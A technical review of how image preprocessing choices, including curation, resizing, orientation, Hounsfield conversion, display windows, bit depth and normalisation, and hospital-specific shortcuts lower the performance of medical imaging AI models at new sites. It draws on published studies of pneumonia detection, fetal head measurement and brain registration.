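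Some curation is much heavier. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, started with 7,470 chest X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana and 48,915 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Both collections mixed frontal and side views, and the labels distinguishing them were unreliable, so the researchers trained a separate network to pick out the frontal views. This left 3,807 images from Indiana and 42,396 from Mount Sinai. The filtering was sensible for a model that reads frontal views, but a hospital that installed the pneumonia model without the filter would send it side views as well.

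Researchers sometimes discard an image from a test because preprocessing failed. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Soliman, 2026) tested a lung nodule detector on 21 CT scans after discarding another, because conversion to the required file format had produced a volume of only five slices. An automated hospital system may instead pass the five slices to the model, which may then report no nodules.

Two preprocessing methods often differ most on unusual images. In an X-ray with pixel values from 0 to 4,000, min–max scaling turns a value of 2,000 into 0.5. If a metal object raises the maximum to 16,000, the same value becomes 0.125, whereas a method that first clips the brightest pixels would still give roughly 0.5. On a collection without such images, the two methods give nearly identical results, so a developer has no reason to prefer either.

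Curation can raise external scores too. In *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, Pearson mentions an external test set of public breast ultrasound images that contained very straightforward examples. Zech and colleagues point out that a model trained on noisy routine data could even do better externally than internally if a physician had picked clear cases for the external set.

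### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

A model relies on a shortcut when its output depends on something that happens to accompany the disease in the training data, rather than on signs of the disease. Image processing can create a shortcut if, for example, one hospital has a larger share of sick patients than another and also sharpens its X-rays more. Sharp edges then predict disease in the training data. They also predict it in the internal test set, which comes from the same two hospitals, so the shortcut raises the benchmark score.

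In a classic demonstration from 2018, Zech and colleagues trained a then-standard convolutional network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of the images were labelled as pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. The model had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from both hospitals combined, but only 0.815 on the Indiana images.

The AUC was only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 on the NIH patients. The combined figure can exceed both because AUC compares images with pneumonia to images without it, and many of these pairs span the two hospitals. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the combined test set came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other images came from NIH. A program that gives every Mount Sinai image a high score and every NIH image a low one therefore ranks 0.92 × 0.80, or about 74%, of the pairs correctly.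 Another 25% are pairs from the same hospital, which tie and count half. This gives an AUC of about 0.86 for a program that uses no information from the lungs, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

The model did about as well on X-rays from Indiana as it did within Mount Sinai, so most of the apparent fall from 0.931 to 0.815 came from an internal score that was too high.

To use this shortcut, a network must recognise the hospital. Zech and colleagues trained another network to do this, and it identified the hospital correctly for 99.95% of the NIH images, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of those from Indiana. The metal markers that show left and right differ between hospitals and helped a lot, but the network did not need them. When each NIH image was divided into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The researchers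 suggest that subtle differences in acquisition, image processing or compression may be responsible.

At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without a single error in 6,254 test images. The two departments had machines from different makers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with inverted brightness, so that air appeared white. The researchers noticed the inversion only when they looked through the images afterwards. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so even a model built for one hospital could have used the inversion to help predict pneumonia.

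They also tested whether a model relies more on the hospital when the hospital better predicts pneumonia. They drew five training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every group 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the groups differed only in how those cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
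| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The model with the worst internal score scored best in Indiana. A developer who chose among these five models by benchmark score would have chosen the worst one for a new hospital. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that set contained only 39 pneumonia cases, but the internal gains are far too large to be chance, and none of them appeared in Indiana.

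Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, created shortcuts on purpose, including one where they processed images differently depending on the diagnosis. Using X-rays from 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure, they found that a network could detect preprocessing steps from the image alone. When an attribute matched the diagnosis perfectly in training, the model often predicted the attribute instead of the disease.

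Their most detailed figures concern age rather than image processing. They trained a model to detect heart failure on data in which the patients with the condition were mostly older. Its AUC was only 0.66 when that pattern was absent. When the researchers instead trained a network on pneumonia and then adjusted only its last layer for heart failure, the AUC rose to 0.84. The X-rays evidently contained more information about heart failure than the first model had used.

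Removing the traces is difficult. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) took 100,000 images from each of four public chest X-ray collections and tried to make them alike. They saved all the images as JPEG files with the same compression, resized them, standardised the intensities of each image, cropped to the lungs and put black patches over the top corners, where markers usually are. A ResNet-50 still identified the source collection with an F1 score of 99.3 out of 100. F1 combines the share of a collection's images that the network finds with how often it is right when it names that collection. The score was still 99.0 when they blacked out everything except the heart, the lungs and nearby vessels.

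Dack and Dai also replaced the X-rays with bare outlines of the organs, and the score was still 88.6. An outline has no brightness or texture, so much of the difference between the collections must lie in body shape, positioning or framing. The rise from 88.6 to 99 probably comes from the pixel values, which scanner processing and file conversion affect. Converting all files to the same format does not undo earlier changes. For example, two of the four collections came as PNG files, and another research group had already converted one of these from DICOM.

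A model that can recognise which collection an image came from may not use that information to make a diagnosis. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports near-perfect recognition of the same four collections and links these signatures to the drop in diagnostic models' performance from one collection to another. Zech and colleagues provide stronger evidence for the link, because they varied how useful the signature was across five training groups and kept everything else the same. The CVM study offers a weaker hint. Its heat maps, which mark the regions that influenced a model's output, often highlighted rulers and bands of light at the image edge, in both correctly and incorrectly classified cases.

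### How far scores fall at other hospitals

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies of 86 algorithms, 70 of which (81%) performed worse on external data. The loss was at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 algorithms, and at least 0.10 for 21 of those. *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* (Ridley) reports that 46.5% of the algorithms changed by less than 0.05 in either direction and just under 5% improved by 0.05 or more.

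The studies in the review may not be typical. Only three collected any data prospectively, and the external test sets were generally much smaller than the development sets, which makes individual results noisy. Yu and colleagues could not pool the results because the studies differed too much. They also warn of possible publication bias. Developers have little incentive to publish a model that failed elsewhere, so such bias would probably mean that the true losses are larger than the reported ones.

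A more recent review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025), found smaller losses in AUC. Its search for CT and MRI studies published since 2022 that reported both internal and external results found only six. The median fall in AUC was about 0.03 across the four studies that reported it both internally and externally. The largest loss was in specificity, which fell from 94% to 70% for a winning model from a 2022 competition on neck fractures, while its sensitivity held steady (85% internally, 86% externally). With that drop, the model flags 30 of every 100 patients without a fracture instead of 6. The review describes external performance as consistently lower, although specificity rose in two of the six studies.

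Higher internal scores do not guarantee a smaller drop in performance on external data. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer*, a meta-analysis of models that predict whether treatment before surgery has eliminated a tumour, found that internal AUCs rose slightly between 2019 and 2026 while external AUCs trended downward. Later studies may simply have used harder external test sets.

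None of these figures measures the effect of preprocessing alone. The neck fracture model, for example, was tested on an older group of patients, and the external test used 50 people with fractures and 50 without, a very different mix from that in an emergency department. In the pneumonia study, the Mount Sinai patients were on average 14 years older than those in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which are often used for inpatients too unstable to move, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labels also differed, because the software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted pneumonia as present even if the radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility. Zech and colleagues resized the images from all three sources to 224 × 224 pixels, so a mismatch in resizing did not affect their result.

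Yu and colleagues looked for study characteristics associated with a larger drop in performance and found none. This is weak evidence against any particular cause, including preprocessing, because a review can test only the characteristics that its studies report.

Researchers can learn more by changing one factor at a time. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) found that switching scanners lowered performance most for MRI, moderately for X-ray and only slightly for CT, on average. The paper attributes the small drop for CT to the standardised way in which CT machines acquire images.

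Soliman also kept the patients the same. He ran the lung nodule detector, which was trained on the LUNA16 benchmark, on the original 21 scans and on altered copies. Averaging neighbouring slices to imitate 5 mm slices reduced its sensitivity from 45.2% (57 of 126 nodules) to 26.2% (33 nodules). Adding noise to imitate a lower radiation dose reduced it by only 3 to 4 percentage points. The reference answers and the weights were also identical each time, so the thicker slices alone account for the 24 additional missed nodules. The low sensitivity on the original scans is harder to explain, because the detector may well have been trained on some of them. Soliman treats them as external data, but LUNA16 is a selection from the same public collection.

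## Resizing, cropping and orientation

Slice thickness, which Soliman varied, is one of several geometric properties that can differ between training and use. Others include the proportions of the image, the size of a pixel in millimetres, the width of any empty border and the direction the patient faces. Radiologists adjust to most of these differences without noticing, but a network may not unless its training images varied in the same way.

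### From millimetres to pixels

The early layers of a typical network apply small filters, often 3 × 3 pixels, to every part of the image, and later layers combine the results over larger areas. The network therefore learns shapes at particular sizes in pixels, and changing the number of pixels per millimetre changes the size at which the same anatomy appears.

The field of view can change how large a lesion appears in pixels, even when the image dimensions stay the same. CT scanners usually store slices of 512 × 512 pixels, whether the slice covers 350 mm or 500 mm of the patient. At 350 mm, each pixel is 0.68 mm wide and a 10 mm nodule spans about 15 pixels, compared with about 10 pixels at 500 mm. A program that checks only the image dimensions would accept both slices.

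Many networks also require an input with fixed proportions. If an image has other proportions, the software can stretch it to fit (direct resizing), which turns circles into ellipses. It can instead shrink the image evenly and fill the leftover space with zeros (letterboxing), which preserves shapes but leaves fewer pixels for the anatomy. Or it can crop a region with the right proportions, which may cut off the finding.

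A border of zeros does not affect the output of a small filter applied to the middle of the brain. But some layers depend on the whole grid, for example because they normalise by its mean or assign each region a position. A wider border changes both the mean and the positions.

Orientation errors often come from confusing two conventions. In the RAS convention, the three axes of a brain scan run towards the patient's right, front and top. In LPS, which DICOM uses, they run towards the left, back and top. Software that treats an LPS grid as RAS turns the head halfway round, so the face points backwards. People would notice that immediately, but a mistake in the left–right axis alone is much harder to see because the brain is nearly symmetrical.

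### A fetal head on a handheld probe

Obstetricians measure fetal head circumference on ultrasound to estimate how far a pregnancy has advanced. HC18, a common benchmark for automating this measurement, contains 1,334 images from 551 women at a Dutch hospital. Gao, Hart and Sullivan (2026), in *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*, trained a small network on HC18 and ran it unchanged on images from a $1,350 handheld probe. The network outlines the head, then a program fits an ellipse to the outline and converts the ellipse's circumference to millimetres.

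On 200 held-out HC18 images, the average error was 2.34 mm. This may slightly understate the error on new patients, because the researchers describe dividing the data by image, and some women contributed several images.

The handheld images are 987 pixels wide and 1,424 high, but the network takes inputs 768 wide and 512 high. Gao and colleagues compared three ways to make them fit, using the same 18 patients and the same five trained copies of the network:

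- Direct resizing divides the width by 1.3 and the height by 2.8. By these dimensions it squashes the head by a factor of about 2.2, although the paper gives 2.3.
- Letterboxing divides both by 2.8 and adds zeros at the sides. The picture then occupies only about 355 of the 768 columns.
- The two-pass method letterboxes the image to locate the head, then crops a window with the right proportions around it from the original image and runs the network again.

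The table gives the average difference from the head circumference measured on hospital equipment the same day.

| Preparation | Mean error (mm) | Standard deviation across the five copies (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct resizing | 49.45 | 12.03 |
| Letterboxing | 16.59 | 0.57 |
| Two-pass crop | 16.12 | 0.62 |

With direct resizing, the model underestimated the circumference of every head, by 16% of the 312 mm average. The outlines must have been wrong, because the program stretched each one back to the original proportions before fitting the ellipse, so a correct outline of the squashed head would have given the correct circumference. The paper's explanation, that a compressed head fits an ellipse that is too small, does not account for this stretching. The network had trained on flipped, rotated and rescaled heads, but apparently never on squashed ones. The large disagreement among the model's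 five copies also suggests that the shape was unfamiliar.

Gao and colleagues cropped the HC18 images to 768 × 512, the network's input size, so direct resizing and letterboxing produce the same result on them. A program using either method would have scored 2.34 mm, so testing on HC18 could not have revealed this problem.

### How much of the gap is preprocessing?

Gao and colleagues attribute about a third of the gap to preprocessing. This is roughly right if the gap is a ratio. Going from HC18 to handheld images with direct resizing multiplied the error by 21.1. Direct resizing accounts for a factor of 3.07, and the other differences account for the remaining factor of 6.89. On a logarithmic scale, where factors add up, the share due to direct resizing is

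ln 3.07 / ln 21.1 = 1.12 / 3.05 ≈ 37%

In millimetres, the share is almost twice as large:

(49.45 − 16.12) / (49.45 − 2.34) = 33.33 / 47.11 ≈ 71%

The second calculation matches the split in the first section of this report, which subtracts scores. It gives a mismatch effect of 33.33 mm and a site effect of 13.78 mm. An obstetrician would also judge the error in millimetres. The paper's conclusion also wrongly attributes a third of the 6.9-fold increase, from 2.34 to 16.12 mm, to preprocessing. The 16.12 mm already comes from the best of the three methods.

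Some of the remaining 13.78 mm error comes from the reference standard, a hospital measurement that used a different machine and a different image of the same head. Gao and colleagues therefore also traced the skull on each handheld image. The model's error was 10.48 mm against these tracings, compared with 16.12 mm against the hospital measurement.

For ten patients, the researchers also had the sonographer's manual measurements of the handheld image. These differed from the hospital record by 14.38 mm on average, compared with 12.69 mm for the model's measurements of the same patients. The model's values were below the sonographer's in all ten cases, by an average of 8.12 mm. Adding a constant to the model's values, estimated for each patient from the other nine, reduced the average difference between the model and the sonographer to 3.49 mm. The researchers thought of this correction only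 after seeing the results, and it made the model agree less well with the hospital record.

Head size may explain another part, because the same percentage error amounts to more millimetres on a larger head. HC18 includes pregnancies from about 13 weeks, when the head is still small, while the handheld images are all from the third trimester.

The study is small, with one clinic, one sonographer and one probe. Of 32 acquisitions, four lacked a usable image or a reference measurement. The researchers excluded another ten because the tracing and the hospital record differed by more than 10%, a sign that the record belonged to a different image. A single non-expert made the tracings with the hospital value in view, which probably brought the tracings closer to the recorded values. These limitations cast little doubt on the comparison between direct resizing and letterboxing, since every patient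 served as their own control and the difference was large, but the half-millimetre advantage of the two-pass method is too small to mean much.

### The LUMIR dispute

The fetal study changed the shape of the anatomy in the images. A brain registration network has performed worse even when the anatomy kept its size and shape and only the border around it changed.

Registration software calculates a warp, a displacement for every voxel that makes one scan match another. Older methods improve the warp step by step for each new pair of scans, while a trained network predicts it directly. To score a warp, researchers apply it to the outlines of brain structures in one scan and use the Dice score to measure their overlap with the outlines in the other.

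LUMIR is a registration challenge whose entrants train on 4,014 T1 scans of healthy people. The organisers also tested the trained networks, without retraining, on other kinds of scan, including T2 and FLAIR images, scans from a very strong 9.4-tesla magnet and scans of macaque brains. *Beyond the LUMIR challenge* (2025) reported that the networks remained robust to most of these changes. Networks took the top ten places on the main test. FireANTs, the best step-by-step method, came 12th, and no step-by-step method reached the top ten on the other kinds of scan.

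In *The LUMirage*, Jena, Chaudhari and Gee (2025) disputed the claim about unfamiliar scans. They repeated part of the evaluation with two versions of FireANTs and with VFA, the network that had come fourth on the main test. They developed FireANTs, so they have a stake in the result. The organisers' paper has a similar conflict of interest, since its co-authors include the two researchers who developed the winning network. The table gives Jena and colleagues' average Dice scores.

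| Type of scan | FireANTs Greedy | FireANTs SyN | VFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.836 | 0.830 | 0.823 |
| T2 | 0.796 | 0.820 | 0.552 |
| T2* | 0.701 | 0.716 | 0.607 |
| FLAIR | 0.705 | 0.666 | 0.637 |

VFA nearly matched FireANTs on T1 scans, the type it was trained on, but was far behind it on T2 scans. This is evidence against a general claim of robustness, though it comes from one network, which was not the winning one.

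A separate experiment tested the effect of preprocessing on VFA, a network trained on grids of 192 × 160 × 224 voxels. The original scans measured 208 × 256 × 256, about twice as many voxels. With all four types of scan, VFA performed significantly worse on the original grids than on cropped ones. The paper calls this a catastrophic failure and shows the drop only in a plot. Both versions had 1 mm voxels and differed only in the number of voxels and the amount of border, although the paper says the network is locked in to a "voxel size". The experiment does not show which part of the network caused the failure.

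Changing the orientation from RAS to LPS made no significant difference. Registration may be unusually robust to this change because both scans change orientation together and the network only has to match one to the other. A model that identifies which side of the brain a tumour is on does not have that advantage.

Preprocessing also affected how the methods compared with each other. When the organisers aligned the macaque scans to a human brain template, VFA performed substantially worse than FireANTs. When Jena and colleagues, who developed FireANTs, aligned the scans to a macaque scan instead, VFA performed almost as well, with a Dice score of 0.822 for the main tissue types against 0.829 for FireANTs Greedy.

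The organisers had also resampled all scans to 1 mm voxels, including 9.4-tesla scans with voxels as small as 0.6 mm. In the re-evaluation, using 0.6 mm voxels raised the Dice score of FireANTs by 0.016 (Greedy) and 0.025 (SyN) on scans of 12 people. VFA could not process these scans because a grid of 0.6 mm voxels has 4.6 times as many voxels as a 1 mm grid, and the network ran out of memory on a 48 GB graphics card.

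Even the scoring involves resampling. A warp rarely moves a voxel exactly onto another, so the software has to assign the moved point to a brain structure. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the label of the closest voxel. Linear interpolation weights the surrounding voxels and uses the label with the largest total weight. In two dimensions, suppose a point's four neighbours have weights of 0.36, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.16, and the closest belongs to structure A while the other three belong to structure B. Nearest-neighbour interpolation labels the point A, but linear interpolation labels it B, by 0.64 to 0.36.

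The choice of interpolation matters most for small and thin structures. Jena and colleagues found that, with outlines of 133 brain structures like those used in LUMIR, switching from linear to nearest-neighbour interpolation lowered VFA's Dice score by about 0.10. The top ten methods on LUMIR's main test all scored between 0.76 and 0.79, so this scoring detail can change a result by about three times the range separating the leading methods.

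It may also be one reason the two groups disagree. In the re-evaluation with the 133-structure outlines, VFA scored 0.595 on T1 scans and FireANTs Greedy scored 0.729, the reverse of the organisers' ranking. Jena and colleagues suspect differences in preprocessing and label interpolation, but the organisers had not described their procedure in enough detail to check.

The organisers came closest to replying in a January 2026 revision of their paper. They maintain that the networks outperform step-by-step methods on unfamiliar scans, but concede that this depends on consistent preprocessing. They had aligned all the test scans, resampled them to 1 mm and cropped them to a uniform size, just like the training scans. Citing work by Jena and colleagues, they write that the networks are unlikely to work on arbitrary new data without adjustment.

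This also limits a claim by Learn2Reg (2025), the challenge series that includes LUMIR, that the networks perform well across varying resolutions. The original scans varied in resolution, and some were blurrier than others, but all had 1 mm voxels by the time they reached the networks. Jena and colleagues published their re-evaluation in conference proceedings in July 2026 and still list high sensitivity to preprocessing among their main findings.

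### One name, several resizing routines

A hospital can match the training size, proportions and orientation and still give the model different pixel values, because software libraries implement resizing differently. For example, the "bilinear" resizing in two widely used libraries, Pillow and OpenCV, calculates each new pixel from its nearest neighbours when enlarging an image. When shrinking an image, Pillow averages over a wider area so that every original pixel contributes, while OpenCV's bilinear routine still uses only the nearest neighbours and skips the pixels in between.

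Suppose a row of black pixels (value 0) contains one bright pixel (value 100), and the row is shrunk to a quarter of its length. OpenCV makes each new pixel by averaging the middle two pixels in a group of four. If the bright pixel is one of those two, the new pixel has a value of 50. If it is at the edge of the group, it disappears. Pillow spreads it over two new pixels, with values of about 22 and 3 or 16 and 9, depending on its position. A tiny calcification on a mammogram could therefore become a sharp dot, a faint smudge or nothing, even though both programs use "bilinear" resizing.

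*SysNoise* (2023) measured the effect of such differences on everyday photographs. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 to recognise objects and then changed only the resizing routine. The table gives the percentage of photographs the model classified correctly. "Nearest" copies the closest original pixel, and "mixed" means the routine varied randomly during training.

| Routine in training | Tested with Pillow bilinear | Tested with OpenCV bilinear | Tested with Pillow nearest | Tested with OpenCV nearest |
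|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 76.6 | 75.3 | 72.2 | 72.1 |
| OpenCV bilinear | 75.8 | 76.7 | 75.3 | 75.2 |
| Mixed | 76.2 | 76.4 | 75.9 | 75.8 |

The network trained with Pillow's bilinear routine lost 1.2 percentage points when tested on images resized with OpenCV's bilinear routine, and about 4.5 points with nearest-neighbour resizing. The network trained with OpenCV's bilinear routine lost at most 1.4 points in these tests. OpenCV's routine skips pixels, so this network had trained on rougher images, which may have prepared it for the jagged edges that nearest-neighbour resizing produces. Pang and colleagues saw a similar asymmetry between light and heavy preprocessing of brain MRI.

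The size of the network matters too. In a broader comparison, which used a third library for training, ResNet-50 lost an average of 0.75 points and at most 1.7 when the resizing routine changed. A tiny network designed for microcontrollers lost an average of 4.0 points and at most 9.3. Models for cheap portable devices, such as the fetal head model with its 130,000 weights, may therefore be more at risk, although *SysNoise* did not test any medical models.

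The loss on medical images could be larger or smaller than on photographs, depending on the task. Networks that outlined roads, cars and other regions in street scenes lost less than 0.1 points when the resizing routine changed. Networks that located individual objects lost up to 3.2 points on the usual measure for object detection. A model that outlines a whole lung probably resembles the street-scene networks more, while one that searches the lung for small nodules probably resembles the object detectors more.

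## Pixel values and file conversion

An image can have the right size and orientation but still reach the model with the wrong pixel values, and software rarely catches this. A network built for three colour channels stops with an error if an image has only one. But networks ordinarily don't check whether the values are in Hounsfield units or whether black means air, so they return a score even when the values are wrong.

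*MIRROR* (2026), a system that drafts radiology reports, first converts every DICOM file by applying the rescale slope and intercept, then the display window, and correcting inverted greyscale. According to the paper, skipping any of these steps "silently" trains a model on images no radiologist would recognise. A hospital that skips one sends such images to a model trained on correctly converted ones.

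### Hounsfield units

For CT, the slope and intercept turn stored values into Hounsfield units (HU). If μ is how strongly a material absorbs X-rays, the scale is

HU = 1000 × (μ − μ_water) / (μ_water − μ_air)

This puts air at −1000. *Random Window Augmentations for Deep Learning Robustness in CT* (Østmo, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2025) reverses the order of subtraction in the denominator, which would put air at +1000.

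If the hospital's software skips the conversion in the earlier CT example, which had an intercept of −1024, every value is 1,024 too high. If the next step clips values to the range from 0 to 100, almost the whole body turns white, because everything above −924 HU has a stored value above 100. Anyone viewing the image would notice, but when the transfer is automatic, it may be that nobody views it. Converting twice is just as bad, since tissue of 40 HU ends up at −984, close to air.

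Some file converters apply the slope and intercept and others leave the raw values, so it is easy to convert pixel values twice or not at all. *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (2026) used raw chest CT volumes in NIfTI, a research format without the DICOM header, and took the slope and intercept from the metadata that accompanied the collection.

Some models are unaffected by this mistake. *Foundation Models vs. Radiomics for Lung Computed Tomography* (Neukirch et al., 2026) compared networks that convert CT slices into lists of numbers for a classifier. One of them, Curia, comes with a program that subtracts each slice's mean and divides by its standard deviation. An error of 1,024 in every pixel also raises the mean by 1,024, so it cancels out. For another network, DINOv3, the researchers clipped the values to between −1000 and 400 HU, so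 the same error would turn everything with a true value above −624 HU white.

### Display windows

A window has a level L (its centre) and a width W. The software clips all values to the range from L − W/2 to L + W/2, then rescales them:

output = (HU − (L − W/2)) / W

Kline and colleagues' example CT pipeline uses a window level of 50 and a width of 100, so it keeps 0 to 100 HU. Tissues of 30 and 70 HU become 0.30 and 0.70, a difference of 0.40. With the DINOv3 range of −1000 to 400 HU, they become 1,030/1,400 = 0.736 and 1,070/1,400 = 0.764, a difference of about 0.029. If a model were trained with the narrow window and the hospital used the wide one, the model would receive one fourteenth of the contrast between these tissues.

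The table repeats the calculation for other windows. Three come from the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), which describes Google's medical model for images and text, and the lung window comes from the zero-shot study.

| Window | Range (HU) | 30 HU becomes | 70 HU becomes | Difference | Difference in 8-bit grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, brain | 0 to 80 | 0.375 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 128 |
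| Kline and colleagues | 0 to 100 | 0.300 | 0.700 | 0.400 | 102 |
| MedGemma, soft tissue | −135 to 215 | 0.471 | 0.586 | 0.114 | 29 |
| DINOv3 | −1000 to 400 | 0.736 | 0.764 | 0.029 | 7 |
| Lung | −1350 to 150 | 0.920 | 0.947 | 0.027 | 7 |
| MedGemma, bone and lung | −1225 to 1025 | 0.558 | 0.576 | 0.018 | 5 |

Besides reducing contrast, the wrong scaling gives normal brain tissue roughly the value that blood had in training. Brain tissue measures roughly 30 HU and fresh blood roughly 70. After the wrong scaling, normal brain has an input value of 0.736, which corresponds to 74 HU in a model trained with the 0 to 100 window. These figures describe only the input, and the resulting loss of accuracy depends on the model and the task.

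An engineer who finds the mistake can sometimes reverse it. If the file still holds exact values between −1000 and 400 HU, software can calculate the 0 to 100 HU window from them. An 8-bit copy has only about 18 grey levels between 0 and 100 HU, each about 5.5 HU wide. Software cannot recover the wide window from the narrow one, because clipping has made 150 HU and 1,000 HU the same white. Østmo and colleagues make this point about clipped scans in general.

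Developers do not agree on a standard clipping range. *View it like a radiologist* (2023) found that the ranges used for outlining the liver and its tumours vary greatly. *GreenRFM* (2026) clips chest CT to between −1000 and 200 HU and rescales it to between −1 and 1. Soft tissue at 30 HU becomes 0.717, close to the 0.736 of the DINOv3 pipeline, but lung at −850 HU becomes −0.75, compared with 0.11 in the DINOv3 pipeline. A quick check on soft tissue alone would therefore miss the difference.

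Even the correct window can fail on another hospital's scans. According to Østmo and colleagues, contrast agent brightens the liver by at least 50 HU about a minute after injection. A liver that starts at 55 HU would then exceed 100 HU and appear uniformly white in a 0 to 100 HU window. According to *Stochastic tissue window normalization of deep learning on computed tomography* (2019), models trained with a fixed window may generalise poorly to scans with different contrast or from different machines. Because the preprocessing is identical in such cases, the performance loss is part of the site effect, although a wider window might have prevented it.

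### MRI and inverted X-rays

MRI pixel values have no standard unit, so software has to set the scale from the image itself, and developers do this in different ways. *Revisiting 2D Foundation Models for Scalable 3D Medical Image Classification* (2025) standardises the values using the mean and standard deviation for two of its MRI tasks. For a third, it clips them at the 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles and rescales them to between 0 and 1.

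In the earlier example, with a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 100, standardising turned a voxel of 600 into 2.0, which is very bright. If the two percentiles are 100 and 900, the other method turns the same voxel into (600 − 100)/800 = 0.625. In the standardised scans used to train a model, 0.625 would represent a voxel of about 463, which is ordinary tissue. The program raises no error because both numbers are plausible inputs.

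A field in an X-ray file's header specifies whether low pixel values are displayed as black (MONOCHROME2, the usual setting) or white (MONOCHROME1). Software that ignores this field turns every MONOCHROME1 image into a photographic negative. Rescaling the values to between 0 and 1 does not correct the inversion, so the model receives 0.2 where it should receive 0.8. If one program corrects the image but leaves the old label in the header, a later program can invert it again.

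*ReXGradient-160K* (2025), a public collection of chest X-rays, inverted its MONOCHROME1 images before release. A hospital that installs a model trained on them has to invert its own MONOCHROME1 images too. If it doesn't, its average results could still look reasonable, because only some machines write MONOCHROME1 files, as in the emergency department at Mount Sinai. In a hypothetical hospital where 5% of X-rays reached the model inverted and sensitivity on those fell from 90% to 30%, overall sensitivity would fall only to 87%. Dakkak, Li and colleagues (2020), in *MLModelScope*, call such mistakes "silent errors", which are hard to find because the pipeline is correct for most inputs and wrong for a few.

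### Reducing images to 8 bits

A 12-bit X-ray has 4,096 possible pixel values, and an 8-bit copy has 256. Each grey level in the copy replaces 16 of the original values, so a faint edge where the values differ by only 10 may disappear. If the software applies a window first, the 256 levels cover a narrower range, and less detail is lost within it.

The window may depend on who exports the image. *QICOM* (2026), a program for assessing image quality, writes PNG files with the window currently on the screen, so two people could export the same scan and get different pixel values. These files suit figures, but according to the program's documentation they should not be used for measurement. 16-bit PNG gives finer grey levels but still clips everything outside the window. The program's TIFF export keeps the physical values.

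Bit depth also causes problems when software rescales pixel values by the largest value the file format can hold. *EPRA U-Net* (2026), which outlines strokes on MRI, divides 8-bit images by 255 and 16-bit images by 65,535. This works if the image uses the whole range, but a 12-bit image stored in a 16-bit file reaches at most 4,095, which becomes 0.06 after rescaling. The model would receive an almost black image, while an 8-bit export of the same scan could range from 0 to 1.

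A careless conversion can do more damage, turning bright areas into bands of black and white without warning. In NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical arrays, forcing 16-bit whole numbers into 8 bits keeps only the remainder after division by 256, so 255 stays the same, but 256 becomes 0 and 300 becomes 44.

### Normalisation constants

Many networks start from weights trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. Their developers usually subtract ImageNet's mean from the pixel values and divide the result by ImageNet's standard deviation. For the red channel, the mean is 0.485 and the standard deviation is 0.229, so inputs from 0 to 1 become values from about −2.1 to 2.2.

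*EPRA U-Net* rejects these constants for greyscale MRI because they would introduce a systematic bias. Khan, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large-Scale Public Data for Artificial Intelligence-Driven Chest X-Ray Analysis and Diagnosis*, use them for their X-ray classifiers to keep the inputs on the scale that the pretrained weights need. Both choices can work, because subtracting one constant and dividing by another loses no information, and a network can adapt to the result during training. A hospital needs to use the same constants when it runs the trained network.

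Networks within one product can need different preprocessing. Khan and colleagues normalize pixel values with the ImageNet constants for the classifiers, but only rescale them to between 0 and 1 for the network that outlines the lungs, which they trained from scratch. An engineer who used the same routine for both would give one network the wrong inputs, and it would still run.

Developers can also take the constants from their own training set, as in *Uncovering Latent Pathological Signatures in Pulmonary CT via Cross-Window Knowledge Distillation* (2026). The hospital then needs that mean and standard deviation along with the model's weights. If it calculates new ones from its own patients, it changes the model's input. For example, if the training mean was 0.40 and the hospital's is 0.50, both with a standard deviation of 0.20, a pixel of 0.60 would become 0.5 instead of 1.0.

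Normalising each image separately needs no shared constants and removes many differences between machines. But the rest of the image then affects each pixel's value, as the metal object did in the earlier X-ray example. With the per-slice method used for Curia, tissue of 40 HU gets a value of 0.76 in a slice with a mean of −300 and a standard deviation of 450. The same tissue gets 0.40 in a slice with less lung, where the mean is −100 and the standard deviation is 350.

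### Chest X-rays as DICOM files and as JPEG copies

Public chest X-ray collections often contain converted copies, and the conversion can change the pixel values as well as the file format. MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 377,110 images, exists as DICOM files and as JPEG copies, which its creators made by histogram equalisation followed by JPEG compression at quality 95. *When are radiology reports useful for training medical image classifiers?* (2025) applied the same steps to X-ray-like images calculated from CT scans before giving them to pretrained X-ray networks.

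Histogram equalisation spreads pixels evenly over the grey scale by replacing each value with, roughly, the share of pixels that are equally dark or darker. If an X-ray has values from 0 to 4,000 and 40% of its pixels are at or below 2,000, equalisation turns 2,000 into 0.40 × 255 = 102. If a wider black border raises the share to 60%, the same value becomes 153. Simple rescaling between the minimum and maximum gives about 128 in both cases.

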